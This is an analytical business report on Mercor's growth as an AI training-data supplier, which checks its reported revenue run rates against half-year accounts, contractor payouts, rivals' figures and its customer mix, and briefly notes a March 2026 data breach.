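In June 2026 Mercor reported that its work with Trajectory Labs had raised the pass rate of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%, according to Backlist's *@mercor_ai* (2026).

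The most detailed experiment followed in September, when Mercor and the team behind SkyRL, open-source training software developed at Berkeley, trained the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks. The model's pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of the gain remained when the model worked with very different agent software, and its score also rose on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work that Mercor did not create. Mercor released the trained model, the training code and records of the test runs, so outsiders can check much of the work, but the training tasks are for sale and remain private.

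The September report concludes that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because the best single algorithm change added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10–12. But that total reflects the data and the algorithm together, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed on its own. Fixing faults in the agent software also made a large difference, raising a smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training began.

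None of these experiments included a second model trained on cheaper tasks or a competitor's tasks for comparison. They show that a few thousand expert tasks can improve an open-weight model's performance on similar work, but not that Mercor's tasks are better than anyone else's.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which training on criteria written by experts improved models ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gains carried over to agent benchmarks that the models had not trained on.

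The benefit of Mercor's data to its largest customers is harder to estimate because labs do not publish such results. Their models start from a much higher level than those in the experiments, so the gain from each task could be smaller. Labs keep ordering, which suggests that they see a benefit, and they can measure it better than anyone else.

### Why labs outsource some of the work

Labs have always done part of this work themselves. Before Mercor, they used their own data teams and academic partners as well as outside suppliers, according to Contrary Research. Working in-house lets a lab control the process, own the data, and avoid revealing its model's weaknesses to a supplier that may serve several competitors.

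Invisible Technologies, which competes with Mercor, argues that building in-house works well in coding and math, where a lab's staff already know what a correct result looks like. It says labs cannot hire enough specialists in law, health care and finance to cover every kind of work in those fields. Invisible sells the alternative to building in-house, but its argument is plausible, because few of a lab's engineers could say whether the liability clause in a supply contract is unusual.

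Software engineering is the largest field that suppliers report, and AI labs employ some of the world's best software engineers, so a lack of expertise cannot fully explain why labs outsource this work. They probably outsource much of it because of its volume and timing. Writing fake server logs or checking thousands of coding tasks would take their engineers away from research, and a lab may need several hundred people for six weeks and none of them afterwards. Mercor can assemble such a group from people it has already screened and end the project when the lab has what it needs.

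Labs also use outside suppliers because the work covers a wide range of subjects, and a lab would not hire permanent specialists for one set of tasks. Alex Ratner, chief executive of the supplier Snorkel AI, said that his company had received a request for woodworking.

Labs generally train the models themselves. They decide which weaknesses to work on, combine data from several suppliers and closely guard the details of their methods. Mercor therefore has limited information about how well its data works, which is one reason it runs its own experiments. Foody and colleagues write that training models helps Mercor check the quality of its data and decide where to assign experts.

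Mercor has also begun to sell ready-made data. It advertises more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, and customers can extend many of the sets with custom work, according to Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*. A lab can train on the ready-made tasks immediately, but a custom order makes more sense for a weakness in its model that only the lab knows about. Mercor pays experts once to write each ready-made task and could license it to several customers, unless one buys exclusive rights.

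## From $500 million to $1 billion, September 2025 to early 2026

Mercor's run rate rose from $500 million in mid-September 2025 to $1 billion in early 2026, most likely in late February. That is growth of about 13% a month, compared with 31% a month between March and September. In dollars, though, the increase of $500 million was larger than the $400 million increase of the previous six months.

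### The October 2025 funding round

On October 27, 2025, Mercor announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion, five times its valuation in February. Felicis led the round, as it had in February, and Benchmark, General Catalyst and a new investor, Robinhood Ventures, joined. A few months earlier, Mercor had been aiming for a valuation of $8 billion. By September it was asking for $10 billion and telling potential investors that it already had several offers, according to TechCrunch's *Mercor quintuples valuation to $10B with $350M Series C*.

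In *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, Foody (2025) listed three uses for the money: "Vast talent network", "Better matching" and "Faster delivery". Newsio describes these as recruiting more experts, improving the systems that match them to training work, and delivering that work sooner. Foody did not say in the post how much would go to each.

Mercor could probably have kept growing without the round. Peechu, a managing partner at Felicis, writes in *The Horizon of Expertise* that the founders "don't necessarily need the capital" because Mercor was profitable and had never lost an enterprise customer. He was announcing his own firm's investment, but Mercor's $6 million profit in the first half of 2025 supports his claim about profitability.

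Cash can still help a profitable staffing business grow. If Mercor pays its contractors every week and a lab takes an assumed 60 days to pay its bill, Mercor has to cover two months of contractor pay. At a $500 million run rate, with 60–70% of gross revenue going to contractors, that is $50–58 million. At $1 billion, it doubles. The new money would have covered either amount several times over.

In February 2026, Mercor acquired Sepal AI, which built reinforcement learning environments and handled complex data projects for AI labs. Contrary Research suggests that Mercor may also have gained Sepal's relationships with researchers at the labs. The deal came too late to explain much of the rise to $1 billion.

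The $10 billion valuation was 20 times Mercor's gross run rate in September, but 50–67 times the net run rate that Sacra's figures imply. In an April 2026 analysis for Sacra, *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, Asplund (2026) put valuations in this market at about 30 times annualized net revenue. Mercor's gross run rate had doubled by then, which reduced the $10 billion valuation to 25–33 times its net run rate, so the October investors had in effect paid in advance for the next few months of growth.

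### When the run rate passed $1 billion

The best evidence for the date is a post on X in which Foody wrote that the run rate was above $2 billion, up 100% from four months earlier. On July 10, 2026, 中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, described the post as recent. The other sources give wider date ranges.

| Source | What it gives | Implied date for $1 billion |
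|---|---|---|
| Sacra | $760 million at the end of 2025 (estimate) | After December 2025 |
| 茄子 | $2 billion in June 2026, a doubling since the start of the year | Early 2026 |
| 中财网 | Over $2 billion, double the level four months earlier | Late February or early March 2026 |
| Asplund | $1 billion in April 2026 (estimate) | By April 2026 |

June was the last full month before Foody's post was reported, and four months earlier was February. If he was counting back from early July, the comparison would be with early March. 茄子 writes that the growth rate had doubled since the start of the year, but this is probably a garbled version of the same claim about revenue.

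The half-year accounts suggest about the same timing. Of the $614 million in first-half revenue, about $167 million came in June. The remaining $447 million averages $89 million a month for January to May, or $1.07 billion annualized. If revenue rose steadily over those five months, it would have passed $83 million a month, a $1 billion annual rate, in February or March.

Mercor's run rate therefore most likely reached $1 billion in February, and March is the main alternative. If Sacra's estimate for December is correct, reaching $1 billion in January would have required growth of almost a third in one month. But Foody wrote only that the run rate was about $1 billion four months before his post, so it could have reached that level earlier.

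Sacra's figure of $760 million for the end of 2025 may also be too low. Mercor's implied revenue for the year suggests that it made roughly $65–75 million a month in the last quarter, or $780–900 million annualized, although this calculation depends on an estimate of revenue for the first nine months.

Contractor pay provides a second check on the run rate. Peechu wrote in October that Mercor had been paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day on average. If that average includes weekends, annual pay was $548 million, and at Sacra's 60–70% contractor share the gross run rate would have been $780–910 million. If it covers only weekdays, the run rate would have been about $560–650 million. Either way, Mercor had passed $500 million by late October, and much of the increase to $1 billion may have come in the autumn rather than after the new year.

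### How fast Mercor's rivals were growing

Mercor can be roughly compared with its competitors on gross revenue. Data suppliers that rely on contractors include contractor pay in the revenue they report, according to Asplund's *Handshake vs Mercor*. However, only the figures for Mercor and Handshake are labeled "gross", so the comparison assumes that the others also include contractor pay.

Handshake's AI training business grew even faster than Mercor. The Information reported that its gross annualized revenue rose from $5–10 million in the spring of 2025, a few months after it started, to $550 million by January 2026 and nearly $1 billion by April. Asplund estimates that it was $80 million in August 2025, which would mean Handshake added about $470 million by January, almost as much as Mercor added between September and February.

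Asplund gives a higher total of $1.1 billion for Handshake in April, which includes about $150 million from its college job site. His estimate for AI training alone is $950 million, close to The Information's figure. He also says the AI training business grew by 1,800% in a year, which implies about $50 million in April 2025, several times what The Information reported.

A smaller rival, micro1, followed a path similar to Mercor's. It was founded in 2022 as a recruiting company with an AI interviewer called Zara, and later moved into training data. Contrary Research reports that its annualized revenue grew from $7 million at the start of 2025 to over $100 million in December. Asplund estimates $300 million for April 2026. He describes this as 140% growth in a year, but that would mean $125 million in April 2025, which conflicts with Contrary Research's figures.

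The figures for the three older suppliers are less current.

| Supplier | Earlier figure | Latest figure up to April 2026 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $500 million, September 2025 | $1 billion, about February 2026 | Run rate, from Foody |
| Handshake (AI training only) | $550 million, January 2026 | Nearly $1 billion, April 2026 | Run rate, reported by The Information |
| Scale AI | $870 million, 2024 | $1.5 billion, undated | Run rate, estimated by Asplund |
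| Surge AI | None | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Full-year revenue, from Contrary Research |
| Turing | About $120 million, 2023 | $300 million, 2024 | Annual figure from Asplund; 2023 worked back from his growth rate |
| micro1 | Over $100 million, December 2025 | $300 million, April 2026 | Run rate, estimated by Asplund |

Scale's $1.5 billion may be from before Meta's June 2025 investment, since Asplund lists it next to the valuation from that deal and says it was up 97% on the year before. In April 2026 he also still listed Surge at $1.2 billion, the same as its 2024 revenue. Either company could be much larger or smaller now.

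### New demand or work taken from rivals

Mercor, Handshake and micro1 together added far more revenue than Scale could have lost. At the end of 2024, Mercor's run rate was $34.6 million by Sacra's estimate, micro1's was about $7 million, and Handshake had barely started selling training data. In the spring of 2026, their combined run rate was at least $2.2 billion.

Scale's entire 2024 revenue was $870 million, about two-fifths of that increase. Even Asplund's higher figure of $1.5 billion would cover only two-thirds of it, and Scale says its data business has grown since the Meta deal. If all the newcomers' growth had come from older rivals, Scale, Surge and Turing would together have lost almost all of their 2024 revenue of roughly $2.4 billion. None of them is known to have lost revenue on that scale, although without recent figures for Surge, a smaller loss there can't be ruled out.

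Most of the growth must therefore have come from new spending. The market also seems to have grown faster than forecasters expected. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry* puts the American market at $2.7–5.0 billion in 2024 and projects $10.3–19.0 billion by 2030, or growth of about 25% a year. The six suppliers in the table had combined revenue of about $2.4 billion in 2024, and their latest figures add up to about $5.3 billion, so their sales roughly doubled in about 16 months. The comparison is loose because it mixes run rates with full-year revenue, and the suppliers also have customers outside the United States.

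Suppliers were also competing hard for each order. Asplund regards the service as a commodity with low switching costs. The Information reports that teams at the labs, and even individual researchers, often sign their own contracts with data startups. Anthropic has tried many of these startups, whereas at OpenAI a central data team manages the relationships. When teams sign their own contracts, a supplier can win its first project at a lab without displacing anyone, but another team at the same lab may prefer a competitor.

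Peechu's claim that Mercor had never lost an enterprise customer is compatible with this kind of competition. A lab could move half of its orders elsewhere, reducing Mercor's revenue, and still be a customer.

In the clearest case of work moving between the newer suppliers, Mercor lost work. Meta paused its contract with Mercor after a data breach there in March 2026, and Asplund names this as one reason for Handshake's growth. Handshake added roughly $400 million between January and April, some of which may have come from work that Mercor would otherwise have done. But Handshake had already reached $550 million before the breach, when Mercor was also growing quickly.

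### What AI labs budgeted for training data

The labs' budgets should show the same increase, but few figures are public. The largest is the rough estimate in *Feeding the machine* of over $10 billion for 2025. The JoAI's *OpenAI Boosts Data Spending Alongside Tesla's Robotaxi Tests* treats that amount as an established annual figure. It also repeats the story of Scale's order for 1,200 engineers, so it probably draws on the same reporting and adds no independent support.

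*How AI labs are hiring people to train models*, a guide on the website of the recruiting company HeroHunt, gives a lower estimate. It cites industry insiders who say that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were each spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on human-made data and feedback by 2025, and in some cases over $1 billion. If each of the four spent $1 billion, the total would be $4 billion.

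That is closer to the six suppliers' $5.3 billion than the $10 billion estimate is. The gap between $5.3 billion and $10 billion could come from other suppliers, the labs' own data teams, and growth at Surge and Scale since their last published figures. The $10 billion estimate could also have been too high. Mercor's implied 2025 revenue of $361 million would be less than 4% of $10 billion.

For individual labs, the evidence is patchier still:

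- Anthropic may have spent far less than the $1 billion it had discussed for reinforcement learning environments. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by a venture capital firm, estimates its annual spending across vendors focused on coding and computer use at only tens of millions, though that may leave out broader suppliers such as Mercor and Surge.
- Google's planned $200 million for Scale in 2025 was only one supplier's share, so its whole data budget was presumably larger.
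- OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites audited figures obtained by the Financial Times. A data budget of $1 billion would have been about 5% of that.

For Meta there is only the HeroHunt guide's range.

While Mercor's run rate doubled, OpenAI raised its forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2026. The forecast was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $25 billion by the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Data is a small part of such a budget, so a lab can double its orders from data suppliers without adding much to its total costs.

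The price of computing also gives labs a reason to buy more good data. People interviewed by Barber and Denain put the usual price of one reinforcement learning task at $200–2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing. A lab that saves $1,000 by ordering a poor task may therefore waste more than twice as much on training. Labs also need more tasks as they expand their computing for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain report that OpenAI's spending on computing for research was due to double in 2026, to about $19 billion.

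Labs were also extending training to more kinds of office work. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which tests models on real tasks from paid occupations. Contrary Research says labs have since increasingly used training methods that depend on expert judgment.

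At $200–2,000 a task, $1 billion a year would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Environment startups told Barber and Denain that a typical contract is worth six or seven figures a quarter. Mercor's $1 billion run rate is $250 million a quarter, which would take 50 contracts at $5 million each. Mercor must have had either dozens of such contracts or a few far larger ones.

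## The doubling to $2 billion by June 2026, checked against the accounts

Foody wrote on X that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to July 6. Foody said revenue had doubled in four months, or grown about 19% a month, compared with about 13% a month over the winter.

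Like Mercor's earlier figures, this one is gross. This Week in Startups, a newsletter, credits The Information with the description "gross annualized revenue".

### Three starting dates for the doubling

Foody's "four months" leads back to late February or early March, but other accounts suggest that the doubling began in January or April.

The January date seems to come from loose retellings of The Information's report. 茄子 writes "since the start of the year", while This Week in Startups says only "earlier this same year". In *When you go from $2 million a month*, a May 8 post on Mercor's engineering blog, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) also write only that the company crossed $1 billion "earlier this year".

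The April date comes from Asplund, who estimated $1 billion for that month. This was his latest figure for Mercor, and he did not claim that Mercor had only just reached $1 billion.

Gazetteer SF, citing Forbes, reports that Mercor was bringing in $83.3 million a month when its run rate crossed $1 billion. That figure equals $1 billion divided by twelve, so it may have been calculated from the run rate rather than taken from Mercor's books. If it did come from the books, it suggests that Mercor calculates its run rate by multiplying a month's revenue by twelve.

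### Revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026

The Information reported the half-year total of $614 million on July 21, two weeks after Foody's post. About 91% of it came from AI model makers. If the 70% increase over all of 2025 was rounded from a figure between 65% and 75%, revenue for that year was between $351 million and $372 million, close to the earlier estimate of $361 million.

Revenue for the first half of 2025 was probably $50–65 million, so half-year revenue grew about nine- to twelvefold in a year, not by the 70% in 茄子's summary.

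Adding the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 gives revenue of roughly $910–925 million for the twelve months to June, less than half the $2 billion run rate. The Information also mentions gross revenue of $10 million "two years ago". If that figure is for 2024, Mercor took in about $985 million from the start of 2024 to the end of June 2026, by which time its run rate had reached $2 billion.

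A gap of this size is normal for a company growing so quickly and does not mean that Foody exaggerated. Testing his claim requires comparing the monthly revenue it implies with the half-year total.

### What each month would have brought in

If Mercor made $167 million in June, a twelfth of $2 billion, that month would account for 27% of the half-year's revenue, compared with 17% if revenue had been the same every month. The other five months would average $89 million, so the $2 billion run rate would be based on one very strong month.

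The table shows two ways Mercor could have doubled its run rate while growing at a steady 19% a month. In one, each run rate is a whole month's revenue times twelve, so revenue was $83 million in February and $167 million in June. In the other, each run rate measures the pace at the end of the month, for example the latest week's revenue times 52. Revenue for the whole month is then lower, because the pace was still rising during it.

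| 2026 | Run rate from the whole month | Run rate from the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | $70 million | $64 million |
| February | $83 million | $77 million |
| March | $99 million | $91 million |
| April | $118 million | $108 million |
| May | $140 million | $129 million |
| June | $167 million | $153 million |
| Half-year total | $677 million | $622 million |
| Reported in the documents | $614 million | $614 million |

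If the run rates are based on whole months of revenue, steady growth would have produced $63 million more than Mercor made. If they reflect its pace at the end of each month, steady growth gives a total within $8 million of the accounts. Foody's claim therefore closely matches the accounts if the $2 billion was Mercor's pace in late June.

Growth may not have been steady. If revenue stayed flat in the spring after the data breach in late March, then jumped in June, that could also bring the whole-month total down to $614 million.

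Foody's other statements make that less likely. 20VC published a podcast interview with him on June 1, *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), and its page gives a run rate of $1.5 billion. In the interview, Foody said Mercor had added $300 million of annualized revenue in the previous 60 days, according to Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*. The run rate was therefore about $1.2 billion around the end of March.

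If the run rate rose from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion over April and May, revenue in those two months was about $225 million. If June brought in the full $167 million, only $222 million is left for January to March. With $83 million in February, January and March would average about $70 million each. Revenue would have had to fall in March, although the breach came too late in the month to explain the drop.

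If the pace instead rose from $1.5 billion to $2 billion during June, revenue for the month was about $146 million. That leaves $243 million for the first quarter, or $81 million a month, which roughly fits with Mercor reaching a $1 billion pace in February. June revenue was therefore probably around $145–155 million, somewhat below the $167 million implied by the headline $2 billion pace. This estimate depends on figures from a podcast, and Foody may have recorded the interview some weeks before it came out.

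The same arithmetic helps in choosing between the competing dates for the $1 billion run rate. If monthly revenue had grown steadily from $83 million in January to $167 million in June, the six months would have totaled $727 million, far too much to match the accounts. If monthly revenue was $83 million in April and doubled by June, the first quarter must have averaged $82 million a month. Mercor would then have been at a run rate of about $1 billion all winter, with growth resuming only after April. Foody's date of late February or early March fits best.

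### Whether both figures measure the same revenue

These comparisons assume that Mercor defines revenue the same way in its run rate and its financial documents. Both figures are labeled "gross," which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

A company can calculate a run rate from the hours its contractors log, the invoices it sends or the contracts it signs. Accountants would normally count revenue only as Mercor delivers the work. Suppose a lab signs a $30 million order in June and Mercor delivers a third of it by the end of the month. A run rate based on signed orders would include all $30 million, but the half-year accounts would include only $10 million. Foody's phrase "net new ARR" in the June interview could refer to signed orders or delivered work.

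Mercor may also have revised the figures since. The Information published its report only three weeks after the end of June, so the half-year total probably comes from Mercor's internal accounts rather than an audit. Later corrections, such as credits for work a lab rejected, would mostly affect the latest months.

The run rate closely matches the late-June pace in the accounts, so the two probably don't define revenue very differently. If the run rate had included hundreds of millions of dollars in undelivered orders, the accounts should have shown a much lower pace. But a difference of 5–10% could go unnoticed, because the uncertainty about how Mercor measures a month is at least as large.

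### What contractor pay implies

Mercor's payments to contractors can be used to check its revenue run rate without relying on how the company defines revenue. Mercor has given daily payment figures several times, and Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of gross revenue, so the payments can be converted into run rates.

The conversion also depends on whether "a day" means a calendar day or a working day. Brazeal and Shimozawa's May 8 post gives figures of over $2 million paid out every day and over $14 million a week on the platform. The weekly figure is seven times the daily one, so Mercor was counting calendar days.

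| Date | Paid to contractors | Implied run rate, calendar days | Implied run rate, working days | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Over $1.5 million a day | $780–910 million | $560–650 million | $500 million in September |
| May 8, 2026 | Over $2 million a day | $1.04–1.22 billion | $740–870 million | Over $1 billion |
| June 1, 2026 | Over $3 million a day | $1.56–1.83 billion | $1.11–1.30 billion | $1.5 billion |
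| July 2026 | Over $3 million a day | $1.56–1.83 billion | $1.11–1.30 billion | Over $2 billion |

The October figure is from Foody, as reported in Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. On the calendar-day reading, Mercor's run rate was at least $780 million that month, above Sacra's estimate of $760 million for the end of December. The mismatch may be partly because contractors received a larger share of revenue in 2025. 茄子 gives a gross margin of about 27% for that year. If nearly all of the other 73% went to contractors, $1.5 million a day implies a run rate of about $750 million.

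Even then, Mercor would have reached Sacra's December level two months early, which is another sign that the December estimate is somewhat low. Growth must also have slowed sharply over the winter, to roughly 7% a month between late October (about $750 million) and late February ($1 billion), so the doubling by June was a real acceleration.

The calendar-day figure for May fits a run rate that had passed $1 billion, but it is low for the date. Steady growth would have put Mercor's run rate at about $1.4 billion by the end of April, with contractors earning $2.3–2.7 million a day. That is still "over $2 million", and Sacra attributes the same wording to earlier disclosures, so Brazeal and Shimozawa may have repeated an older figure. If $2 million was up to date, contractor pay rose by half in less than a month, since Foody put it at over $3 million a day in the June 1 interview.

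That June figure agrees well with the $1.5 billion run rate. At exactly $3 million a day, contractors would receive 73% of that run rate, which is slightly above Sacra's range and above the 70% maximum implied by Foody's stated gross margin of 30–40%. The run rate was therefore probably a little above $1.5 billion by then. Counting only working days gives at most $1.3 billion, which is too low.

Contractor pay matches the $2 billion run rate less closely. That run rate would require paying contractors $3.3–3.8 million a day, and the latest public figure, in Mercor's July job listings, is over $3 million. The actual amount could be far enough above $3 million to fall in that range, or the listings may repeat the number Foody gave in May or June. Payments also lag slightly behind the work. At growth of 19% a month, a one-week lag would make the run rate look about 4% lower than it is. Contractor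 pay therefore supports a run rate of at least $1.6 billion by the summer, but does not independently confirm $2 billion.

If contractors received 60–70% of the half-year total of $614 million, they earned $368–430 million in 181 days, or $2.0–2.4 million a day. That average is consistent with daily pay above $1.5 million in October and above $3 million by June. The accounts and the payout figures come from different people and measure different things, so their agreement is good evidence that Mercor's revenue was roughly as large as it reported.

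### Whether June was a spike

By Foody's figures, Mercor's run rate was $1.5 billion at the time of the June 1 interview and over $2 billion by the end of that month, so half of the $1 billion increase since February came after the interview.

A few large orders could explain such a jump. The 5,000-contractor project in the earlier example added about $260 million to the run rate, so two projects of that size would cover the whole increase in June. June also ends a quarter, and labs that buy by the quarter might hurry to use up a budget or accept finished work before it closes. That would shift revenue from July to June, though there is no direct evidence that it happened at Mercor.

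On the other hand, June followed months of growth. By the time of the interview, Mercor was already paying contractors over $3 million a day, which implies a run rate of at least $1.56 billion without any June orders. If June was unusual, that probably affected no more than the last $400 million or so of the $2 billion.

According to 茄子's summary of The Information's report, Mercor told investors that it expected its annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. That would be growth of 40% in the six months from June, when it was $2 billion, or about 6% a month. If annualized revenue had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached almost $5.7 billion by the end of the year.

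Mercor may have thought it could sustain $2 billion and set a cautious target, which is sensible for a company that will have to explain any miss to its investors. Or its managers may have known that some of June's work was about to end. If sustained revenue was closer to a $1.5 billion run rate, reaching the forecast $2.8 billion would still take growth of 11% a month. The forecast therefore suggests that Mercor did not expect revenue to collapse after June, but it does not show that July's revenue was as high as June's. Mercor was also trying to raise money at the time.

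Foody was more optimistic in the podcast interview, where, according to Podcast Digest, he expected contractor pay to reach $9 million a day within twelve months, and perhaps more. That would triple contractor pay in a year, which is growth of almost 10% a month. Using Sacra's range for contractors' share of revenue, $9 million a day would mean a run rate of $4.7–5.5 billion by mid-2027, compared with about $3.9 billion at the pace of the investor forecast.

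If Mercor meets its forecast, its 2026 revenue will be roughly $1.8 billion, which is less than $2 billion but about five times its 2025 revenue. This assumes that monthly revenue grows steadily from $167 million in June to $233 million in December, which would add about $1.2 billion in the second half of the year to the $614 million from the first.

### Sacra's estimate of $3 billion for October

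Sacra estimates that Mercor's gross run rate was $3 billion at the end of October 2026. If so, Mercor passed its year-end forecast at least two months early, growing nearly 11% a month after June. October's revenue would have been about $250 million, and June's revenue would clearly not have been a spike.

Sacra does not name a source for the $3 billion figure, and neither Mercor nor its chief executive appears to have published it. Foody announced the new funding on November 10, but his post contains no revenue figure. Riley, covering the announcement that day, took the $2 billion figure from the July post. If Mercor had reached a $3 billion run rate, it would have had good reason to mention it alongside a $20 billion valuation. Still, Foody may have preferred not to, or Sacra may have learned the number from an investor who could not be named.

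Sacra's record on Mercor is mixed. Its $2 billion figure for June matches Foody's post, and its half-year total matches The Information's documents, but both figures were already public. Its estimate for December 2025, made with less information, looks too low compared with the accounts.

A new payout figure would help test a $3 billion run rate, at which contractors would earn $4.9–5.8 million a day, well above the $3 million in Mercor's July listings. The most recent run rate from a named person at Mercor is still the $2 billion for June.

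## Which customers paid for the growth

AI labs paid for most of the growth. About 91% of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs train, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That share comes to about $559 million, which leaves roughly $55 million from all other customers.

Mercor has not published a breakdown by customer, and none appears to have leaked, so most of the 91% could come from a single lab, or several labs could have paid similar amounts. The figure covers only six months. For earlier periods, the only information is a general statement in 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026) that most of Mercor's past revenue came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and similar developers.

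### The customers behind the 91%

Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. According to 茄子, its fundraising materials also list Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, the asset manager Blue Owl, and the bank Citi.

Journalists have identified a few more customers. Meta was one until the spring of 2026, and Nvidia became a large one that year. *揭秘Mercor* (周一笑, 2026) reports that Cognition placed orders early on, when Mercor began to bypass Scale and sell directly.

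| Customer | Business | What is known about its orders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI lab | Kept its projects running after the March 2026 data breach; no amounts |
| Anthropic | AI lab | No amounts |
| Google DeepMind | AI lab | No amounts |
| Reflection AI | Newer lab with open-source models | No amounts |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Newer lab | No amounts |
| Meta | Social media company that trains its own models | A large project involving short videos in 2025; suspended work in spring 2026 |
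| Nvidia | Chipmaker that trains its own models | Tens of millions of dollars in one quarter of 2026, for data from experts in law, finance and science |
| Cognition | AI coding company | Early orders, amounts unknown |
| Ramp, Blue Owl, Citi | Financial companies | No amounts |

Some projects run under code names, and Mercor does not officially tell the contractors working on them who the customer is. This helps labs keep their research private, but a contractor who describes a project to a journalist may have to guess which company ordered it.

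If the labs still supplied 91% of revenue at the $2 billion run rate, they were spending $1.82 billion a year with Mercor. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounted for three-quarters of that, they were paying Mercor an average of $455 million a year each. The HeroHunt guide put a big lab's entire 2025 spending on human-made data at hundreds of millions of dollars, or in some cases over $1 billion. Unless the smaller labs bought far more than a quarter, the three must have either increased their budgets considerably since 2025 or given Mercor a very large share of them.

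Nvidia is the only customer whose spending is even roughly public. In August 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor at a $20 Billion* reported that Nvidia was considering investing in Mercor, which supplies data for Nvidia's open-source Nemotron models. Mercor had earned tens of millions of dollars from Nvidia in the previous quarter, according to *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of that report. Mercor has set up a team that works only for Nvidia.

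"Tens of millions" could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million. Mercor's gross revenue from April to June was about $370 million, by the estimate based on Foody's podcast figures. If that was the quarter in question, Nvidia accounted for 5% to 24% of it. That is a lot from a customer that also buys data from Turing and Scale, has its own data staff, and still relies heavily on AI-generated data to train Nemotron, as 金融界 notes.

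### Whether app developers and large companies drove the doubling

The half-year accounts do not fit the claim, made by a person close to Mercor, that the growth came from Fortune 500 companies and companies that build applications on top of AI models. Doubling the run rate from $1 billion to $2 billion adds about $83 million to monthly revenue, but all the customers outside the labs together paid only about $55 million in six months.

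How much they contributed to the increase depends on when they paid. The table compares February with June under four assumptions.

| How the $55 million arrived | Other customers in February | Other customers in June | Their part of the $83 million increase | The labs' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it in June | $0 | $55 million | $55 million | $28 million |
| Doubling every month | $2 million | $28 million | $26 million | $57 million |
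| A steady 9% of revenue | $7 million | $15 million | $8 million | $75 million |
| The same amount every month | $9 million | $9 million | $0 | $83 million |

Labs supplied a third of the increase even if everyone else paid nothing until June. That assumption is unrealistic because Mercor already had customers outside the labs. If those customers' spending doubled every month, which would be extraordinarily fast, labs still supplied more than two-thirds of the increase. June's revenue may have been closer to $150 million than $167 million, which would make the increase slightly smaller. Labs would still have supplied some of it in every case, and most of it in every case except the one where other customers paid nothing until June.

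The accounts also make it very unlikely that customers outside the labs drove the earlier doubling, from $500 million to $1 billion. Monthly revenue rose by about $42 million between September 2025 and February 2026. To account for the whole increase, those customers would have had to pay $42 million in February alone, leaving $13 million of their half-year total for the other five months.

The person close to Mercor may have meant that app developers and large companies were the fastest-growing customers, not that they brought in the most money. In the scenario where their spending doubles every month, it grows 16-fold between February and June, while the labs' spending grows by only about 70%. Such a high growth rate is easy to reach because their spending starts at only $2 million a month.

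Foody's November post can be read in a similar way. He writes that "big tech, developers of open models, application layer companies, and the Fortune 500" are adopting what Mercor built for the leading labs. He gives no amounts, and he was describing customers more than four months after the run rate reached $2 billion. Some of the customers on his list also train foundation models. Reflection AI develops open models, and Nvidia is both big tech and an open-model developer, so orders from them would not necessarily reduce the 91%.

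Nvidia's classification could change that percentage. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also trains general-purpose models, and it is not clear whether Mercor's documents count it as a lab or an outside customer. If it is counted as an outside customer, even $20 million from Nvidia would be more than a third of the $55 million, leaving $35 million for Ramp, Citi and all the others combined. If Nvidia instead paid $40 million and were counted as a lab, the labs' share would rise to about 98%.

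If the documents already count Nvidia as a model maker, the remaining labs' share of Mercor's revenue is below 91%. Subtracting $90 million for Nvidia would lower it to 76%. Nvidia could also have accounted for a good part of the doubling. An average of $10 million a month from a customer that had previously bought almost nothing would be 12% of the $83 million increase in monthly revenue, and $30 million a month would be 36%.

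Some app developers also train models for their own products, usually starting from an open model, and Mercor might classify a few of them as model makers. That could make the rival explanation plausible only if these companies were spending as much as the biggest labs, and Mercor did not name any of them among its top customers.

### The March 2026 data breach

Mercor doubled its revenue in the spring of 2026 despite a serious data breach and the loss of one of its best-known customers. In late March, attackers got into its systems through LiteLLM, a widely used software package that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed the breach within days and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

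On June 25, Mercor told its contractors that the attackers had accessed some of its systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the company quickly detected and blocked the activity, and offers two years of free credit monitoring. The notice does not give the amount of data downloaded or the number of people involved.

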